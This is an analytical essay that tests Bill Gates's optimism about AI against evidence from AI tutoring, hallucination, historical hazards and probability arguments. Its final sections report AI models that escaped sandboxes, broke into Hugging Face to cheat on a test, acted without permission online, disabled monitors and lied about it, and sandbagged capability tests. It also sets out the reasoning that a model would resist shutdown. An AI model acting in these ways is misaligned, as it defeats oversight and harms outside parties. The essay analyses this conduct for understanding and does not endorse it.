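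AI can tutor as well as a person when the lessons are tailored to the student. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, the American exam for graduate school. The AI planned its lessons around each student's earlier mistakes. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) tracked undergraduates for seven weeks and concluded that lasting learning depends on how later practice with AI is structured.

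Simply adding an AI tutor to a course can lower students' grades. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In courses where some sections had the tutor and others didn't, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students took much less part in the course's online activities. Only 30 instructors took part, so a few unusual classes could have distorted this estimate, and the estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain.

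A single estimate of AI's effect is hard to interpret without knowing whether students had the tool during the test, which also mattered for calculators. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a review of 69 studies that found a large benefit of 0.7 standard deviations, because the review measured performance rather than learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 studies other than their own and got 0.19. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) estimated 0.14 from ten studies, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47, and suggested that results may depend on whether students kept AI during the test. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a small experiment in which computer science students with AI did better on the coding task but remembered less about it, both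 immediately and 48 hours later.

GovTech reported that on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publication, a journal retracted another optimistic meta-analysis, which had urged governments to promote ChatGPT in education. According to the *Retraction Note*, discrepancies in the analysis had undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions, and its authors didn't reply to letters about it.

### Why chatbots guess

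A calculator is right unless someone presses the wrong key. When a mathematician found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip got about one division in nine billion wrong, the outcry cost Intel $475 million. Chatbots invent facts far more often than that. (These errors are different from deepfakes, which people make in order to deceive.)

Gates predicted in 2023 that developers could teach models to tell fact from fiction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

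In the second stage, developers tune the model to do well in tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing. So the training rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, and taking off three points for each mistake:

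- 50% sure: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should decline.
- 90% sure: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

OpenAI published an example of the difference this makes. On a test of obscure facts, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many false ones.

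Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. By that measure o4-mini's rate was 99% (75 ÷ 76) and the GPT-5 model's was 33% (26 ÷ 78). The firm published these rates on its own test in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

| Model | Company | Guesses on questions it couldn't answer correctly |
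|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These percentages are shares of the questions a model doesn't know, not of all its answers. If a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the other 30, it gives about 18 false answers. A model that knows only 45 but guesses on 4% of the rest gives about two. A student would learn more from the first model, but would also have to catch 18 mistakes that look just like the right answers.

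Gates's forecast was half right. Google's models show that developers can reduce guessing to a few per cent, so hallucination at 2023 rates wasn't inevitable. But one of the strongest models still guesses more often than not when it doesn't have the answer, and it comes from OpenAI, whose work gave Gates hope. He also suggested that teachers have students check the facts in articles written by AI. This is a good exercise, but it only works for students who have learned enough elsewhere to notice what looks wrong.

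### Homework, exams and the four questions

Exams can measure the harm, but schools may not see it early, because AI raises the homework marks they would normally use to spot it. The Decoder reports that a University of California, Berkeley, study of more than 500,000 grades found that the share of top grades in courses heavy on writing and programming had risen 13 percentage points since ChatGPT came out. The increase was concentrated in unsupervised homework. In the Chinese county, each teacher saw a drop in only one subject, and the estimated effect on the county's average didn't reach 10% until June 2025. Research on AI's effects is growing. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers on causal effects in education, up from 20 in its March review.

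In 2026, Gates also began to worry about AI's effect on children's social development, which maths exams don't measure. Calculators are not a useful precedent for this, because children didn't confide in them. Social media is a closer one, and governments were slow to act on it. Australia banned under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook began, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

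Schools can recover from a bad year of homework, because a teacher who sees the problem can have students write their essays in class the following week. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that the loss from five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers seem to be adapting. Recovery is harder for individual students. Chinese universities admit students based on one exam, and graduates who can only do what a chatbot does will be applying for the entry-level jobs that employers may already be cutting.

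The rules for calculators took about twenty years to settle. The SAT, the main American college admissions test, first allowed them in 1994, while England removed them from its national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014. AI has spread much faster. A 2025 survey cited by Strömberg and colleagues found that 84% of American upper-secondary students used AI for schoolwork. Schools can change their rules quickly, though not always wisely. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. The best rule available is probably to put more weight on supervised exams, as Strömberg and colleagues and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommend.

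Students who want to avoid work adapt to whatever teachers do. Gates mentioned software that could tell human writing from AI writing, but nine days after his essay OpenAI withdrew its own detector as too inaccurate. It had caught only 26% of AI-written text. Newer detectors are much better. Pangram, which Contractor and Reyes used, made almost no mistakes in another team's tests, even on text altered by software designed to disguise it. But detectors only work on prose, so they can't show whether a student or an AI worked out a correct algebra answer.

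## How much a record of past success proves

A good record is evidence that the next technology will turn out well, but Gates's list of past technologies is too short and selective to prove much about disasters. He chose the cases and left out some that went badly. Even ten technologies in a row without a catastrophe would be consistent with a one-in-four chance that the eleventh causes one.

A forecast from history depends on its reference class, the set of past cases it draws on, and AI belongs to many such sets. It is an office tool like the word processor, a commercial product whose makers profit if people overlook its harms, and a technology that armies want. Each set has its own success rate, and no formula determines which set to use. Insurers face the same problem with a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons, since smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. An insurer may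 have records of thousands of smokers who run, but nobody has comparable records for breakthrough technologies.

### Precedents the essay leaves out

Gates's history of the car covers crashes but not exhaust fumes. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to cure engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound prevented it. Ethanol would also have worked, but its expected profit was lower. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 of a "serious menace to the public health". Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

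In October 1924, five workers making a lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey went mad and died within about a week. At least six more died at two other sites. At a hearing the next year, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years later, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Based on a 2011 study, the UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year.

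For decades almost all the research on lead came from the industry or from scientists it paid, and they maintained that the amount of lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the Industrial Revolution. Everyone had been breathing the fumes, so there was no unexposed group to make the harm obvious.

The delay was longer with asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust consisted of jagged, glass-like particles and injured the people who breathed it. David Gee's slides, published by CCCEP (2015), a British climate research centre, contrast her warning with a 1906 assurance that factories were now taking trouble to keep the dust down. In 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly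 missed", a remark quoted at the start of Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. Britain did not decide on a ban until 1998. The cancer asbestos causes can take decades to appear, and it also kills people who never worked in a factory. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died at 47 because of damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital. Kazan-Allen, in *The Precautionary Principle*, expects asbestos to have killed 500,000 people in six west European countries by 2029.

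Gates also left out a success in 2023, the ozone treaty, though he has since cited it. Midgley invented CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, a few years after leaded petrol. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the damage in 1974, and governments signed the treaty 13 years later. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that acting from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

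| Hazard | Expert warning | Main response | Delay | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British ban, decided in 1998 | 100 years | 500,000 in six countries by 2029 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25 | Phase-out in the US and Europe | 50–70 years | 1.2 million a year prevented by the phase-out |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | 2.3 million prevented among Americans born 1890–2100, by a US government estimate |

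These cases belong in any fair history, but they are also a biased sample. Asbestos and CFCs appear in the first volume (2001) of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, and leaded petrol in the second (2013). In both volumes the agency asked whether people could have acted sooner on hazards they eventually recognised. Its editors looked for warnings that people had ignored, just as Gates looked for problems that people had solved. A fair sample would start from a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, but no such list exists.

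### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why responses so often come late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Carmakers had designed engines around it and refineries had invested in making it, so removing the lead meant changing both engines and refineries.

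The cases of leaded petrol and asbestos were in one way worse than the dilemma suggests, because experts foresaw the harm. They lacked proof, and the companies best placed to find it had a reason not to look, so waiting for certainty favoured the products already on sale.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can easily reverse and to keep alternatives going. In 2001 the European Environment Agency similarly recommended fewer technological "monopolies", such as asbestos and CFCs. When Gates wrote his essay, eight months after ChatGPT came out, AI was still easy to steer. Two years later about half of American workers used it. People now know more about its harms but have less freedom to address them.

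### What ten safe cases can show

Suppose Gates's critics grant that none of the earlier technologies ended in catastrophe. The oldest way to turn such a record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century. He assumed that every case has the same unknown chance of failure, that the cases are independent, and that before anyone looks at the record, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* cases without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is:

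1 ÷ (n + 2)

For ten safe technologies this is 1/12, or about 8%. For fifty it is 1/52, or about 2%.

The 8% is an average over all the possible chances of failure, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. A common way to find an upper limit is to ask how large the chance could be if a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time. For ten cases:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

For large *n* the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who may think an operation is safe because they haven't yet had a disaster with it.

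The table adds a row for five cases, which is about how many Gates offers, counting cars, nuclear weapons, personal computers, the internet and calculators as one each. The last column uses a rule that the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932.

| Safe cases so far | Laplace's chance that the next one fails | 95% upper limit | Haldane's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% | 2% |
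| 10 | 8% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 0.04% |

Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to the possibility that failure never happens. Haldane gave that possibility a 50% chance and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible failure rates, as Laplace had done with the full 100%. After n safe cases, the chance of failure in the next one is then 1/(n + 2)², or 1/144 after ten. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows how much this matters over a longer run of cases. After ten safe cases, the chance that the next eleven are all safe is 50% by Laplace's rule and 96% by Haldane's. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the gap comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

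*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that Laplace's starting assumption puts half its weight on chances of failure above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a new medicine or machine. In the paper's example, 167 patients have had a new X-ray dye without a serious reaction. The 3/n shortcut puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors start from what they know about the old dye, the limit falls to about 0.11%. Gates could similarly argue that people already know a lot about how inventions turn out, but there is no agreement on which old technologies to compare with AI, as there is among doctors on which old dye to use.

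Laplace knew that his rule used only the number of past successes and failures. He used it to give odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, after 5,000 years of sunrises, but added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood why it rises. Knowing the cause can also lower the odds. In Bertrand Russell's example, a farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck, when its record of being fed is longest.

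### Cases that don't belong in the count

The rule also assumes that every case has the same chance of failure. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) state in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that the calculation doesn't allow the experiment to change from one trial to the next. Gates no longer believes that AI is another trial of the same kind. According to Axios, he argued in his August 2026 essay that AI will be more consequential than virtually any earlier technological change.

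Most of Gates's precedents could never have caused a catastrophe. Calculators, for example, couldn't have killed a city's population, so their safety record is no evidence that people are good at preventing disasters. If only technologies that could kill a large share of humanity count, the list shrinks to nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered pathogens. Laplace's rule with *n* = 2 gives a 25% chance that the next such technology causes a catastrophe, but two cases are too few to tell us much, and both technologies could still cause one.

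Counting years instead of technologies makes the record look longer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so two rival nuclear powers have now avoided all-out war for 77 years. By Laplace's rule, the chance of such a war next year is 1/79, or about 1.3%. But by the same rule, the chance of avoiding one for another 78 years is exactly half, and it stays at about half if one counts in days or months. A count of wars also leaves out the evidence from the near misses in Cuba and at the Soviet warning centre.

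Gates's argument also mixes two records. One is that people have "come out better off in the end", as Gates put it, and the other is that no invention has ended in catastrophe. The first record covers many technologies, but it isn't clean. Leaded petrol probably left people worse off than the ethanol they could have used instead, and a case can be made against asbestos too. With two failures in ten technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of failure of (2 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 25%.

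The record of avoiding catastrophe has no failures, but it is very short. For job losses or deepfakes, the relevant record is how often people came out better off, and one failure in four might be acceptable if people can correct it. For an engineered pandemic, the relevant record is the short one of avoiding catastrophe. Gates's argument sounds strong because it combines many ordinary successes with the absence of catastrophes.

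### Disasters that would leave nobody to count them

A record can also be clean because a failure would have left nobody to keep it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the distortion could be for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. (The word "anthropic" here refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist, and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

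Their example is an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that people have a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth:

- On 500 planets there is no eruption, and all 500 still have people.
- On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on 50.

Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is one in eleven. Their inhabitants would put the chance at about 9% when it is really 50%, so they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, survivors find it in their past with probability:

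PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This figure falls towards zero as *Q* does, whatever the value of *P*. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They use this against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. But if they had destroyed it, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, avoided this problem. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. From the Earth's fairly late formation, they calculated that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

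Thomas (2024) makes the main objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their past, but argues that survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have lived through eleven periods and found one eruption, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50% or one in eleven. As before, they survive one eruption in ten.

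- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 39% if eruptions are rare and 0.14% if they are common. The fact of survival therefore favours "rare" by about 280 to 1.
- Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is about 10% if eruptions are rare and 39% if they are common. This favours "common" by about 4 to 1.

Together they favour "rare" by about 70 to 1. A Martian who had counted one eruption in eleven periods from a safe distance would get the same answer, although his life had never been at risk. Thomas thinks that people who worry about the anthropic shadow have concentrated on the 4 to 1 ratio and neglected the 280 to 1 ratio.

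The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Believers in the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only large fish is no evidence about how many small ones there are. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that there are no small ones. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He wouldn't have noticed anything if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the underlying principles, but his case seems stronger. Toby Crisford had also argued against correcting for the effect in a 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, though he described himself as extremely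 uncertain.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow. He thinks the Earth probably has at least millions of habitable years left, but he concludes from the shadow that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that surprisingly small human actions could set it off. If Thomas is right, the long record without such a catastrophe is a reason to doubt this.

Selection effects therefore weaken Gates's argument less than they first seem to. They don't affect the record on cars or calculators, because everyone could see those failures. They matter a little for nuclear war, which would probably leave some survivors, though on Thomas's view the 77 years without one are ordinary evidence. But 77 years is a short record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, which Thomas notes is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is one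 in 100 million a year than if it is one in 14,000. No human technology has a record that long. Ćirković and colleagues write that deep history generally provides little evidence about dangers people create, and Thomas agrees that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

### The case for relying on history

Everyone who forecasts relies on the past, including people who fear AI. The alternative to a poor set of comparable past cases is usually a story about what might happen, which can be vivid and detailed without being likely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school textbook, who guessed that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years and that about 40% had given up. The book took eight years. The rough record of other projects predicted better than the team's detailed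 knowledge of its own.

Most predictions of doom have also been wrong. Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions, but far fewer than he predicted, because farmers grew far more food. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

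The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers with the anthropic shadow, the idea that people can only look back on apocalypses that didn't happen. If Thomas is right, this is a weak reply. The post also mentions a better one, that there may be specific reasons to fear a particular threat. False alarms about health and the environment may also be rarer than people think. In the second volume of the Environment Agency's study, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four of them genuine, though the other 84 included some risks that scientists were still debating. Some predictions also fail because people act on them, as when governments heeded scientists' warnings and kept the ozone layer from collapsing. That supports Gates's claim that people can manage new dangers, but it's a poor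 reason to ignore later warnings.

Institutions also learn. Midgley could put lead in petrol without any data because nobody had to show that a new chemical was safe. Since 2007, European law has required companies to supply safety data on most chemicals before selling them in quantity. The European Union could enforce rules on AI models less than four years after ChatGPT came out, far sooner than anyone acted on asbestos or lead. Regulators today can also use methods such as crash tests and accident reports, which their predecessors had to invent.

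The strongest version of Gates's argument rests on a reliable process rather than a count of past cases. When people get hurt, others notice, and victims, journalists and scientists press for changes until governments or companies make them. This has happened in many countries and with very different products. Somebody who understands the process can be more confident than Laplace's rule allows, just as an astronomer can be more confident that the sun will rise. The argument is convincing for harms that people can see and recover from. The process worked slowly for lead, whose harm was hard to see, and it would never start if the first failure left no chance to try again.

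## Loss of control of AI systems

The argument from history is weakest on loss of control, because an AI system powerful enough to defeat the people in charge of it might not give them a second chance. Nobody has lost control of AI in this sense yet. But on 11 July 2026, three years after Gates published his essay, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. People who expect a disaster and people who don't can both find support in what happened next.

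### What losing control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. It defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most AI incidents that make the news don't meet the second condition. For example, when an early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you", its maker could still change it or switch it off.

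According to Bengio's panel, loss of control would require three conditions at once. The systems would need the ability to undermine control, for example by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans or copying themselves to computers their developers can't reach. They would also need a tendency to use that ability. And somebody would have to deploy them where they could do damage. A model with a cloud-computing account and permission to spend money, for example, could do damage in ways that a customer service chatbot couldn't.

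The tendency can arise by accident. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and they may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment the panel describes, human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but the answers didn't improve. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from sensible rewards. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A model is "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intended.

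Loss of control could be sudden. An AI system might get past its monitors, spread to computers that nobody is watching and block attempts to stop it, all within days or weeks. Loss of control could also be gradual, even without a misaligned system. Companies and governments would hand over one decision after another because machines are quicker and cheaper, until nobody understood the work well enough to overrule them. Bengio's panel calls this passive loss of control and mostly sets it aside, but cites a clinical study in which doctors got about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology expects people to lose control gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

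Gates's precedents cover something like gradual loss of control. Americans built suburbs that people can hardly live in without a car, and nobody ever made that decision as a whole. But the country still controls its cars because it can pass laws that drivers will more or less follow. An AI system that resisted correction would fit the analogy much less well.

### A failure that leaves no second try

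The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the central argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), 21 years before Gates's essay. He wrote that hazards such as wild animals, car accidents, Chernobyl, epidemics and the two world wars have shaped people's attitudes to danger. People learned to cope with these by trial and error, which was possible because even the worst left most of humanity alive. An existential risk is one that could wipe humanity out or permanently ruin its prospects. For such risks, Bostrom wrote, the approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" is unworkable, and people can't rely on the institutions and habits they developed for other dangers.

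Bostrom's list includes car accidents, so he and Gates could agree about cars, but they disagree about whether the method would also work for AI. One of Bostrom's examples was a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator to do it.

That story is extreme, but the reasoning behind the fear is fairly simple. Bostrom and others developed it over the following years:

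1. Developers train a system to achieve goals, and the goals it ends up with differ a little from the ones they meant.
2. Whatever the goal is, a system that has been switched off or retrained won't achieve it. A system that plans well enough will therefore tend to avoid both, even if nobody taught it to value its own survival.
3. While people can still stop it, open resistance would fail, and good behaviour serves its goal better.
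4. So the warning signs disappear during the period when people could act on them, and the first obvious failure comes when they can't.

Steps 2 and 3 assume a system that keeps stable goals and plans far ahead, which today's models do only erratically. Still, researchers have seen parts of the pattern in the laboratory. Bengio's panel describes models that disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The experimenters set up these situations on purpose, and in the first case they told the models to reach their goal "at all costs", which comes close to inviting such behavior.

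Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can learn only from AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and must then get things right with AI that is strong enough to do so. They compare this task to three kinds of engineering that are hard for different reasons.

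Space probes are hard to get right because nobody can be sent to repair them. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software worked in pounds of force and another team's expected newtons, a mistake that would have been easy to fix on the ground. Engineers can often repair a probe by radio. In 2024 they revived Voyager 1 from about 24 billion kilometres away by moving some of its code off a failed chip. But such repairs are possible only while the radio link works. In 1982 controllers lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars after sending it an update that overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna. AI developers similarly depend on the system continuing to accept corrections.

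Nuclear reactors are hard because a small margin separates a slow process from a very fast one. In a reactor, neutrons from one round of splitting atoms set off the next round. About 99.35% of them come out at once and the other 0.65% come out seconds later. Suppose each round is 0.1% bigger than the last. With the late neutrons in play, a round takes about a tenth of a second on average, and power grows by around 1% a second, which operators can handle. If the prompt neutrons alone could sustain that growth, a round would take about a ten-thousandth of a second:

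1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000 times more power after one second

In 1986, the Chernobyl reactor passed the point where its chain reaction could be controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a similar jump in AI capabilities once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Physicists knew exactly where the reactor's limit lay, but nobody knows whether AI has such a limit.

Computer security is hard because an attacker needs to find only one unusual case that the designers overlooked. Defenders usually respond by fixing the flaw afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a misaligned AI system would search for flaws in its own restraints, and that it might leave no one to fix them.

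These comparisons make a good case that past success can't reassure anyone about this risk, but they don't justify the certainty in the book's title. Engineers sometimes get things right the first time: the James Webb Space Telescope had 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission, and it unfolded perfectly in January 2022. NASA and its partners had spent more than twenty years and about $10 billion on it, and they understood the physics. AI developers work faster and understand their product far less well, which is a reason for alarm but not proof that they will fail.

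### The case for ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who expect AI to change the economy slowly, also think people can keep it under control. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that the main defences belong around the things an AI system might attack. A model often lacks the information to identify a harmful task, since a persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud. Better protection for power grids, software and DNA suppliers works even without that information. The precautions that stop criminals using AI should also stop misaligned AI systems acting on their own.

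They expect companies to want control too, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that the market didn't reward caution in social media, because researchers still can't agree on which harms the products caused.

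They respond to stories like Bostrom's by arguing that nobody would give real power to a system that took instructions so literally. Long before it ran a factory, it would have had smaller jobs and failed at them in ways that people noticed. They see deception as a problem for engineers to test for, like other faults.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that it might turn out to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already settled, and the 2% reflected only what astronomers didn't yet know. A 10% chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects the fact that events could still go either way. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the risk of misalignment small. Astronomers ruled out a collision within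 weeks by observing YR4 further, whereas nobody has an equally decisive measurement to make on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has other weaknesses. It leaves out military uses of AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be greatest. The defences they rely on look weaker than when the essay came out in April 2025, because AI now finds software flaws much faster than people fix them. Their point about markets depends on careless companies bearing the losses from their mistakes.

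Many people in the industry make a related argument that control will fail in small ways before it fails in a large one. Weak systems come before strong ones, so the first attempts to evade people should be clumsy. Developers will notice these attempts, learn from them and have better methods ready for the next generation. OpenAI has long cited this argument as a reason for releasing its models step by step. If the argument is right, loss of control looks more like the other risks in Gates's essay. The first serious test of the argument came in the summer of 2026.

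### The agents that got out

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws. In each problem, an agent must write working attack code for a known flaw. The company had weakened the guardrails that normally stop its models from doing this, as testers usually do when measuring what a model can do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages for the tests.

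*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model got out and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They reached the database that held the answers to ExploitGym. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It announced the break-in on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had done it.

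The models had done all this to cheat on a test. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that they were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and went "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". That sounds much like a small-scale version of Bostrom's calculator. It also weakens the idea that a system taking its goals this literally would fail at smaller jobs first, because these models were among the most capable in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the failure came during testing, before anyone had put the models in charge of a factory.

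Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier OpenAI had described another escape, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-sharing site. OpenAI had paused that model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs (8%), an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. At that rate, the behaviour was more than an isolated accident, at least under those conditions.

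According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' cyber safeguards, and it said the setup didn't reflect commercial use. Investigators found no real-world harm. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

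That last detail is good evidence for ordinary safeguards, since code review is one. But the same trick has worked for people. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept help. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a back door. A Microsoft engineer found it only because he wondered why his logins took half a second longer than usual.

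### Early crashes

In some ways these incidents resemble the first car crashes. People noticed them quickly and could count what had happened. Nobody died, and the companies changed their practices. Anthropic temporarily stopped training some unreleased models, and by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time in less than three months, Osmonbekov reports. Anthropic also paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. Carmakers took more than half a century to accept as much responsibility for crashes.

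However, the company harmed was Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A company that loses control of its model may not suffer the resulting harm itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that markets fail in such cases and regulators have to step in.

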